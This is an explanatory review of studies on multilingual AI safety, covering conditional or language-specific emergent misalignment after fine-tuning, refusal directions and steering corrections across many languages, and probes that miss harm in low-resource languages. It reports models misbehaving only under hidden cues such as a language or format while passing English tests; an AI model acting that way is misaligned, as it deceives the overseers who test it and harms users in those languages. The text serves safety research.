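After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training this model in languages other than English generally made it comply less in English, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer. By contrast, all nine versions of Llama 3.2 3B complied more in English, but only those trained in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish complied more in their own language.

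Models usually started with lower compliance outside English, which Hawkins and colleagues think may reflect weaker language ability. If so, some of the rise in compliance in Portuguese could come from the model getting better at Portuguese. They also did not test the Portuguese version in a language such as Hindi, so it is unclear how far the change spread.

### Misbehaviour in only one language

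A model could also learn to misbehave in only one language. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show a similar effect with other cues. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

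The same happened with insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When it was instructed to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

None of the cues they tested was a natural language, but language would be an obvious cue for a model to learn. If all the harmful examples in a training set are in Portuguese and all the harmless ones are in English, language separates them as cleanly as fish separated the recipes. The model might then misbehave only in Portuguese and pass every English test. The Tiny Aya experiment cannot rule this out, because its harmful training data was all in English, with no harmless examples in other languages for contrast. Commercial training data may well contain that contrast.

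No published study seems to have tried such a mixture, and no one appears to have caused emergent misalignment with Hausa or Yoruba data and then tested for it in English.

### Why repair may not spread like damage

Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to doubt that English training can repair a model in Hausa, even if it can damage one there. They fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original code data. Repair is uncertain even without such cues. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for answer length.

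The LoRA formula shows how a repair could work in one language and fail in another. Suppose the harmful training adds a push of (k₁·h) r, and English repair training adds an opposite push that responds to a different pattern, k₂. What remains is

(k₁·h − k₂·h) r

In English, both products might be 10, so the pushes would cancel and the model would show no misalignment in tests. In Hausa, the harmful pattern might give 6 and the repair pattern only 2, leaving a push of 4 towards the harmful character. Tests in English would not detect this remaining push. Researchers could find out whether this happens by repairing the misaligned Tiny Aya models with English data and repeating the tests in the other seven languages.

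## Refusal in 23 languages, where the signal is present but weaker

Researchers have tested the refusal direction across languages more than any other safety direction. Their results show how a model can share a direction between languages and still leave some of its users unprotected. However, refusal is a reaction to a single request rather than a character trait. A friendly assistant and a surly one might both decline to explain how to build a bomb.

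### Parallel directions, less distinct groups

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, from German to Yoruba, with Google Translate. They are a different team from the one that found the "toxic persona" feature. In each language, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, taken just before the model begins its answer. These directions were roughly parallel across languages.

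Removing a direction taken from English generally weakened refusal in other languages too, and adding it strengthened refusal. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba it still complied with 28%, about half as many as before.

A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still refuse harmful requests less often in some of them. Before any steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's activations, which form distinct groups for harmful and harmless prompts in English but lie closer together in other languages. The harmful prompts that the model complies with tend to fall between the two groups.

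They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts of the same kind and b its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is the average over all prompts of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama it was 0.496 in English, 0.218 in German and 0.227 in Chinese.

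However, the score is a poor guide to refusal. Yoruba scored 0.317, well above German, although Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts cluster tightly but are still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

A more general problem is that the silhouette score counts distance in every dimension, while refusal may depend mostly on one. Suppose two prompts from the same group are typically 20 units apart, mainly because they concern different topics, and the two groups differ by 10 units along the refusal direction. Prompts from different groups are then about √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 units apart, and the score is only (22.4 − 20) / 22.4 ≈ 0.11. If prompts within a group vary by only about 2 units along the refusal direction, that direction still separates the groups almost perfectly. A low silhouette score therefore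 doesn't show that the model lacks the information it needs to refuse.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found larger differences between languages in Qwen2.5 14B. At layer 30, the layer chosen for English, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of −0.01. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, so measuring every language at a single layer exaggerates the difference. Adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

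### Scores that are in the right order but too low

A model that answers a harmful request in Burmese may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and failed to refuse. The two failures look the same from outside, but the first needs more training, while the second may need only an adjustment. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to tell them apart in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*.

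They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In each language they gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and an LLM judge decided which answers were refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
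|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The averages hide some exceptions. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language.

Aziz and colleagues looked for the signal by deriving one direction from the ten high-resource languages pooled together and projecting the model's activation at the last token of each request onto it. They then computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For most languages the AUC was above 0.85, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

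If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold misclassifies about 23% of requests at an AUC of 0.85, compared with about 7% at an AUC of 0.98.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all move up or down by the same amount. In all three models, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones.

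Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In another language, they average 4 and −2. The gap is 6 in both languages, and if the scores have a standard deviation of 2 around each average, the AUC is about 0.98 in both. But the model lets through 7% of harmful requests in English and 69% in the other language. Moving the other language's threshold to 1, halfway between its two averages, lowers its rate to 7%.

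A real model has no such number for a developer to edit, but adding 4 units along the direction to every activation in that language would have the same effect. Aziz and colleagues added the direction at increasing strengths and restored much of the refusal in low-resource languages, where refusal peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource ones. This kind of offset would also make an English capping floor act at the wrong times.

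The offset cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, harmless requests would score lower too, and the models would refuse fewer of them. But refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for a good part of the increase, since Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba and 43.5% of harmful ones. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average is still 6.5%.

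Some of those refusals may be grading errors. When people checked 600 of the judge's decisions in low-resource languages, they agreed with 92.5%, and in 32 of the 45 disagreements the judge had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal. Grading may also explain why Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma refused 67% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply 43%. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and used a different judge. In English, the two teams' refusal rates for Gemma differ by less than 2 percentage points.

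The gap between harmful and harmless requests can also shrink. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts to extract directions from Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. The directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had cosines of about 0.9 with the English one, but their lengths were 22 to 25, against 37.4 for English. Harmful and harmless prompts in these languages are therefore only 53–60% as far apart along the English direction as they are in English (length multiplied by cosine).

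A new threshold cannot correct for that. If the averages in the invented example were 4 and 1, the best threshold would be 2.5, and it would still misclassify 23% of requests.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The harmless prompts in these 23 languages come from a general collection of instructions and look nothing like requests for weapons. A direction could therefore separate the two groups by vocabulary or style, without representing harm at all. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. They trained a probe on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and measured its AUC in nine other languages, including these:

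| | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. In Amharic the probe was close to guessing once the easy differences were gone.

Balani and Panda doubt that poor translation explains the drop. Their Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts were about equally close to the originals when translated back into English, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But they measured closeness by matching sequences of characters, and a harmless prompt can differ from its harmful lookalike by a single word. If a small translation model turned "kill a process" into something about murder, the translation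 could still score well.

An English probe can also fail because the model represents harm along a different direction in another language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, avoided this problem by fitting separate probes in each of 18 languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length. In three models, the AUC was at least 0.85 in every language group except the lowest-resource one, where it fell, and the late-layer probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed near chance. They conclude that in languages such as Hindi and Swahili the harm signal usually exists but is too weak to trigger refusal, while in the lowest-resource languages the signal breaks down.

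That is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' main claim, which is only that a complete absence of the signal cannot explain many of the failures. But it suggests that the signal in languages such as Amharic and Yoruba is cruder than their AUC figures imply. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of four African languages, also finds only a weak connection to the English safety representation. The evidence that the signal is present is much stronger for high- and medium-resource languages.

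### A correction calibrated with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues' correction classifies each request, then steers the model accordingly. To build the classifier, they extracted a direction from each of the ten high-resource languages and described every request by its ten coordinates in the space those directions span. A simple linear classifier combined the coordinates into one score, which they calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.

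The correction steers the model along the refusal direction at one layer when a request scores above the threshold, and removes the direction when the score is below it, which should prevent needless refusals. The steering strength is the distance between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages, so developers do not have to tune it for each new language.

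When the researchers kept the high-resource direction and moved only its threshold, one or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve classification. Extracting a new direction in the target language from so few examples usually worked less well. So few examples can be enough to set a threshold because it is a single number, while a new direction in Qwen2.5 7B consists of 3,584 numbers.

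The correction was judged by its selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores 0. Averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages, the correction refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of 54.5. Two existing methods, adapted to the same data, scored lower. CAST, which steers only when a prompt is similar enough to a stored direction, reached 33.6. AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, reached 6.8 because it refused more than half of all harmless requests.

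Neither alternative is a hard baseline to beat, because the unmodified models already averaged a selectivity of 34.0 in the low-resource languages. They reached about 87 in the high-resource languages, so the correction closed roughly 40% of the gap.

The results for each model show how much the target-language examples matter:

| Selectivity in low-resource languages | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
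| Unmodified | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| Corrected, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
| Corrected, with 32 target-language examples of each kind | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |

Without target-language data, the correction reduced Llama's average refusal rate for harmful requests from 32.5% to 24.3%. Harmful requests in low-resource languages probably scored below the high-resource threshold, so the classifier labelled them harmless and the correction removed the direction from requests that Llama would otherwise have refused. A developer who validated this version only in high-resource languages could have released it as an improvement and left Khmer speakers less safe.

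If a developer has no examples in a language, examples from another low-resource language may help. Gemma's classifier had an average F1 score of 0.912 on the low-resource language used for calibration and 0.908 on other low-resource languages. In Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the correction preserved general ability, citing nearly unchanged scores on a multilingual knowledge test. However, guessing on this four-option test would score about 25%, and the models scored only 23–35% in these languages before the correction, so the test could hardly have detected any damage.

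### What still went wrong

The three models failed in different ways after the full correction. The table divides all the harmful requests in the six low-resource languages by outcome.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 62.6% | 90.8% | 48.0% |
| Classified as harmful but not refused | 25.3% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| Classified as harmless and not refused | 12.0% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma's remaining failures were almost all classification errors, so a better classifier or threshold could fix most of them. About two thirds of Qwen's failures came after the classifier had correctly labelled the request and the correction had added the direction. In the most extreme case, Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful requests as harmful, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests. Llama's failures were split about equally between the two problems.

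Kompella and Mahajan's work suggests why the signal might not lead to a refusal. In Sarvam-30B, the harm signal appears in the middle layers, but the change that produces a refusal comes later and is almost perpendicular to it. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 (0.43, where 1 is complete overlap), but hardly at all at the last layer (0.03). So the languages share the signal but use largely separate experts to turn it into a refusal.

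Adding the harm direction once, while Sarvam-30B read the prompt, had no effect on its output. When the researchers added it again at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

An answer that isn't a refusal may also be useless to the person asking. Aziz and colleagues told their judge not to count garbled or irrelevant answers as refusals unless they clearly declined. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0–48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. They also gave harmful answers less often in those languages (52.7% of the time, against 64.3% in English),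 but they didn't refuse more often. Some of Qwen's failures in Amharic are probably useless answers of this kind.

Aziz and colleagues also tried the correction on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts.

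It missed even fewer prompts about regional sensitivities, about 3%. But after the correction added the direction, Qwen still failed to refuse 39.4% of these prompts, compared with 27.9% of the whole set, and Llama also failed more often on these prompts than on the whole set. Recognising local harms was therefore easier than producing a refusal. The low miss rates don't measure false alarms, and Aziz and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless prompts in these five varieties.

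### How much of this applies to character

The overall pattern probably applies to personas too. In Yoo and colleagues' measurements of the Assistant persona, low-resource languages also had both an offset and a smaller gap. A detector for a harmful persona will therefore probably need a separate threshold for each language, and in some languages no threshold will work well.

Refusal and character directions may be weaker in some languages for different reasons. Developers do most refusal training in English, so a model may refuse less in Khmer because its training data contains few Khmer refusals. Character directions seem to form very early in pretraining, so they may depend more on the amount of Khmer text in the pretraining data. More safety training in Khmer might then improve refusal without making the model's character more consistent.

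Refusal also tends to be settled early in an answer, while character develops throughout it. Researchers take the refusal direction from activations just before the answer begins, but they compute persona vectors by averaging activations over the words the model writes. Poor writing in a low-resource language can therefore distort a persona vector without affecting a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues also mostly needed to strengthen a desirable response, while a developer dealing with a misaligned persona usually wants to suppress a harmful one.

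Refusal tests can also miss bad character entirely. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that multilingual safety benchmarks usually measure only whether a model refuses, so they don't detect when a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. Emergent misalignment is even harder to catch with refusal tests because it appears in answers to harmless questions.

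Calibration would also be harder. A Khmer speaker can write 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in an afternoon, regardless of how well the model writes Khmer. A detector for an "evil" persona needs malicious and ordinary answers instead. If the model's Khmer is too poor to produce them, native speakers would have to write them, and the activations from their text may differ from those produced when the model generates its own.

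## Literal and locally phrased requests in four African languages

Most studies of refusal outside English use prompts machine-translated from English collections. Speakers of a language may phrase the same request quite differently, and a model that recognises harm in translated wording could miss it in local wording. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues compared the two kinds of wording in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and found very little of the English safety signal with either. This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' finding that the signal is present in Swahili and Amharic.

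### One question in two wordings

The researchers built a dataset called LoDNA from *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 939 English questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and native speakers on the team corrected the results to produce the literal prompts. The same speakers then created the localised prompts by rewriting the literal ones as people in their communities would phrase them, and they checked one another's work.

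As a harmless example, suppose an English prompt asks where to catch a cheap bus across town. A literal Twi version would translate the word "bus", while a localised one might ask about a trotro, the shared minibus that many Ghanaians take.

Many of the published examples change less than that. In a Swahili question about a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes, from *bandia* to *feki*, a borrowing from English. Two Hausa rewrites also change the meaning. One replaces American Indians with people from India who were born in America, and the other turns a question about suing a competitor into a statement. LoDNA therefore tests fairly modest changes of wording, and some of the differences between its two versions may come from changed content.

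### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong and colleagues recorded each model's activation at the last token of every prompt. The difference of means between harmful and safe English prompts gives the English refusal direction, r. They did the same in each African language, once with the literal prompts and once with the localised ones, to get a vector s. The retained component is the dot product of s and r as a share of r's squared length:

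retained component = (s·r) / (r·r) × 100%

The retained component is 100% if harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along r in Swahili as in English. It is 0% if the two groups have the same average score along r, and negative if the harmful prompts score lower on average than the safe ones.

For literal Swahili prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, s·r is 4.73 and r·r is 17.32, so the retained component is

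4.73 / 17.32 ≈ 27.3%

The figure equals the cosine between s and r multiplied by the length of s relative to r, so it can be low because s points away from r or because s is short. In this example, the cosine is 0.463 and s is about 59% as long as r, which gives 0.463 × 0.59 ≈ 0.273.

The table shows the retained component at layer 16, in per cent, with the literal figure first and the localised one second.

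| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

The researchers also plotted the activations and assessed the written answers of a fourth model, AfriqueQwen 8B, but they report no retained component for it. Its developers gave it further training on African languages but no safety training.

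Swahili in Llama is the only pair above 10%, and half of all the figures are negative. The published cosines imply that the vectors for the literal prompts are still between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones. The models separate the "harmful" prompts from the "safe" ones in every language, but mostly along directions other than r.

Native speakers who read the answers also judged that Llama handled harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other three languages. Even in Swahili, the raw projections of harmful prompts on r were negative, though they were higher than those of safe prompts, as they should be. The low scores in both groups may reflect the same kind of offset that Aziz and colleagues found.

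The researchers also trained a linear probe to separate harmful from safe English prompts, which it did almost perfectly, and then applied it to the other languages. In Mistral, the probe gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, although the Swahili vector points slightly away from r. But the researchers report these probabilities only for harmful prompts, so the probe may rate safe Swahili prompts just as highly.

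### Changing the language and changing the wording

LoDNA has a literal and a localised version of each question, which allows a comparison that translated datasets do not. Switching from English to another language lowers the retained component from 100% to at most 28%, and usually to below 10%. Switching from literal to localised wording changes it by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Swahili in Llama, it rises from 27.3% to 27.7%, and for Twi in Qwen, it falls from 8.6% to 6.6%.

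Wording still had some effect, as the localised prompts retained less of the English signal than the literal ones in ten of the twelve pairs. The drop was largest for Hausa in every model, at 2.1 to 3.2 points, though rewrites that changed the meaning may account for part of it. In Qwen, the localised Amharic prompts retained more of the signal than the literal ones. The effect also varied by layer and changed sign for some pairs.

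The two halves of this comparison are not equally reliable. Literal and localised prompts share one set of safe prompts, which cancels when the two vectors are subtracted:

(mean literal − mean safe) − (mean localised − mean safe) = mean literal − mean localised

The comparison therefore isolates the small effect of wording, but the large effect of language could partly reflect differences in the safe prompts, which also change with the language.

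Oppong and colleagues also report that the literal and localised vectors have cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, and conclude that the models represent the two wordings similarly. The shared safe prompts inflate this figure. Suppose both vectors contain the same component of length 10, which comes from general differences between LoDNA and the safe prompts. If each also has a component of its own, of length 2 and perpendicular to everything else, the cosine is

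100 / (100 + 4) ≈ 0.96

So the cosine could be this high even if the model treated harm quite differently in the two wordings.

Averages can also hide individual failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares how models respond to translated and localised versions of the same harmful prompts. The localised versions exposed some failures that the translations missed, but the paper uses them to widen coverage, not as a stronger attack. That fits the LoDNA results, since the average score along r can stay almost the same when some localised prompts score lower and others higher.

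### What the models answered

Oppong and colleagues consider an LLM judge's grades unreliable in these languages, so they instead computed the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones, so wording again made little difference.

The absolute level is harder to interpret because the researchers give no figure for English prompts and the measure misses refusals that don't use standard wording. For example, when asked in Swahili to help open a fake bank account, Llama replied that it was not able to open bank accounts, which is a kind of refusal but not a standard one.

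The probability of refusal also did not rise with the share of the English signal that a language retained. Hausa retained almost none of the signal but had the highest probability of refusal, at 3.6% to 4.0%. Swahili retained 27% of it in Llama, but its probability of refusal averaged about 0.2% across the models, so the figure for Llama alone must be below 1%.

Some answers show that the model did not understand the question. Qwen replied to Twi in French, guessing that the language was Wolof, and answered one Amharic question in Chinese. Mistral produced strings that are not Amharic words. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, similarly found more off-target answers to harmless prompts in those languages than in English.

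Oppong and colleagues argue that in other cases the model understood the request but failed to refuse it. Their main example is a Swahili answer in which Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. But they describe the model's understanding as limited in their annotation of that answer, and the same model produced nonsense for the literal version of the question. The answer is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the harm.

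For Twi, the team also adapted a small set of English prompts that community members contributed. Models tended to be less cautious, or less consistently cautious, with the culturally familiar English prompts than with those from *Do-Not-Answer*. The researchers acknowledge that the set is too small to support firm conclusions.

### Why other researchers find a signal

Aziz and colleagues tested the same Llama and Qwen models and found that harmful prompts in Swahili and Amharic usually scored higher than harmless ones along the team's pooled direction.

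The two teams measured different things, which explains a little of the conflict. A retained component of 8% is compatible with good separation if scores within each group vary very little. But for literal prompts in Qwen, the retained component is negative in both Swahili and Amharic. This means harmful prompts score lower on average, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC well above 0.5. Bad translation is an unlikely reason, since native speakers corrected LoDNA while Aziz and colleagues relied on Google Translate.

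The choice of layer could matter. Oppong and colleagues compared the vectors at layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues picked the layer at which removing their direction most reduced refusal. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova found that the best layer varies widely between languages. The Tajik direction was closest to the English one at layers 20 to 25, and the Bashkir direction was closest at least ten layers later.

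However, Aziz and colleagues chose layer 15 for Qwen, right next to layer 16, so this cannot be the main explanation for Qwen. For Llama they chose layer 10, which is further away, but Swahili in Llama is the one case in which Oppong and colleagues found a clear signal.

The harmless prompts differ much more. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of English instructions into every language, while Oppong and colleagues used separate datasets for English, Twi and Amharic, and a fourth for Hausa and Swahili. The Twi prompts apparently come from a collection of 14,875 sentences, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and folktales, that Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026) describe in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*. Every sentence had to have a subject, a verb and a complement; one example is that people should keep books. Such sentences are mostly statements, while LoDNA consists mainly of questions,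 so the harmful-minus-safe vector in Twi also largely reflects the difference between questions and statements.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Write each harmful-minus-safe vector as h + f, where h reflects harm and f reflects everything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as topic and format. Suppose h is identical in English and Swahili and has length 3, while f has length 6 in both languages and is perpendicular to h. The retained component is then

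(9 + f₁·f₂) / (9 + 36)

where f₁ and f₂ are the English and Swahili versions of f. If researchers translate the same prompts into both languages, f₁ and f₂ may be identical, and the result is 100%. If they use unrelated safe prompts and f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular, it is 20%. If f₁ and f₂ have a cosine of −0.2, it is only 4%. A model could represent harm identically in both languages and still produce a figure as low as those in the table.

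Translated prompts can cause the opposite error, where a direction seems to transfer because it picks up the format of the source datasets. If the two languages shared none of h but had the same f, the retained component would still be 36/45, or 80%.

There is good evidence that f can be large. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones. One pairing was AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 99.5% of the time. They then made the AdvBench prompts harmless but kept their structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probe correctly classified only 20.6% of these as harmless. When they rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96.0%. On the original task, a classifier that only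 counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

The refusal studies by Wang and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, and Ivanova also use prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, so part of what transfers between languages in those studies may be the style of AdvBench. The size of the effect could differ, because *False Sense of Security* mainly examines the last layer and the refusal studies use earlier layers.

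The direction Aziz and colleagues found must capture more than format, since adding it restored many refusals. Their classifiers also worked on harmful prompts from other collections, though accuracy varied by model. On the native-speaker translations by Deng and colleagues, the best Gemma classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's classifier, which combined ten directions, reached 0.765. The harmless prompts in this test still came from Alpaca.

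Mismatched safe prompts also do not explain everything in the LoDNA results. The safe prompts for Hausa and Swahili came from the same multilingual dataset, but in Llama the retained component is 27.3% for Swahili and −1.6% for Hausa. Twi, whose safe prompts look least like requests to a chatbot, scored higher than Hausa in every model.

The harmful questions in LoDNA are also subtler than those in AdvBench. Only 243 of the 939 questions in *Do-Not-Answer* concern malicious uses. Another 117 cover issues such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or treating it as a human, and others ask for medical or legal advice. For many of these, Wang, Li and colleagues accept an answer that disputes the question's assumption or gives general advice with a warning. The vector r therefore reflects both requests a model should refuse and questions it should answer carefully, so "refusal direction" is a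 loose name for it.

Subtle questions would lower the retained component only if the model detects the problem in English but not in the other language. This is plausible, since in Indonesian and related languages, Aziz and colleagues' classifiers made most of their errors on privacy, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording makes the problem less obvious. But subtlety would probably weaken the signal rather than reverse it, so it does not easily explain why so many figures are negative.

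The mismatched safe prompts are the most likely main cause of the conflict. Studies with better-matched prompts suggest that the true result is somewhere between the two. Ifebi and colleagues' language-specific probes could detect harm in Swahili in both Llama and Qwen, even though harmful and harmless prompts clustered poorly. However, such probes cannot show that Swahili shares the English direction. Balani and Panda's English probe had a moderate ability to detect harm in Swahili but almost none in Amharic.

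### A test with matched questions

One experiment could largely settle the matter. Native speakers would write a harmless counterpart to each LoDNA question, in English and in all four African languages, matching its topic, format and length as closely as possible. A question about opening a fake bank account might become one about opening a joint account. Researchers would then recompute the retained component at every layer of the same models.

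With matched questions, f should be close to zero in each language, leaving mostly h. If the retained component for Swahili and Amharic rose well above 10%, the mismatched safe prompts would have caused the low figures. If it stayed near zero at every layer, the models would share little harm signal between English and these languages, and format would probably account for much of the high AUC figures. Balani and Panda's results suggest that the Swahili component would rise more than the Amharic one.

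Neither outcome would show whether an English correction works in these languages. Oppong and colleagues only read the models' internal states, make no causal claim, and recommend activation patching as a next step. Ivanova's results show why an intervention is necessary to test this. The Bashkir and English directions had a near-zero cosine at layer 30, yet removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 87.9% to 97.7%.

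Mismatched prompts are less of a problem when comparing persona vectors across languages, because the model answers the same questions with and without the trait, so the questions' topic and format mostly cancel out. But the answers can still differ in style. If "evil" answers are more theatrical than ordinary ones, two languages' vectors could look alike because both reflect that theatrical style, even if the model represents malice differently in each language.

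## Speech styles and culturally specific characters

If an "evil" vector partly reflects a theatrical way of speaking, it could fail even without a change of language. Dangerous advice is as harmful in a mild, courteous tone as in grand speeches, but the vector might respond mainly to the speeches. It could also miss kinds of harmful character that English-speaking researchers did not think to include. Few experiments test either possibility directly, though several come close.

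### Figures of speech in six languages

Several of the features that Wang and colleagues linked to misalignment in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, so it matters whether tone transfers between languages. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. To get a direction for each figure of speech in each language, they averaged a model's activations over up to 500 human-labelled examples and subtracted the average for literal image captions in the same language. They then added the direction while the model read a prompt that asked it to continue a new caption and didn't mention style. An LLM judge decided whether the continuation contained the figure of speech.

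Across 408 combinations of model, figure and language pair, directions from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The table compares these gains with the gains from each language's own direction, averaged from the published results for four models.

| | Rate without steering | Gain, same language (points) | Gain, other languages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 17.8 | 17.2 |
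| Idiom | 5.8% | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Directions for metaphor, idiom and irony work almost as well across languages as within one. A sarcasm direction has little effect even in its own language, so there is little to transfer. Raising the strength to 1.5 times the usual level in Qwen3 8B didn't help, as none of the continuations was sarcastic and 72% of the English ones graded for coherence were mostly incoherent.

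How much irony a direction adds seems to depend on the size of the model. A language's own direction never added more than 6 points of irony in Qwen3 8B, but in Qwen3 32B it added 29 in German and 23 in Bengali. A shared direction can also fail in one language. In the 32B model, a direction averaged over the other five languages added 31 points in English, three times as much as the English direction did, but only 4 in Bengali.

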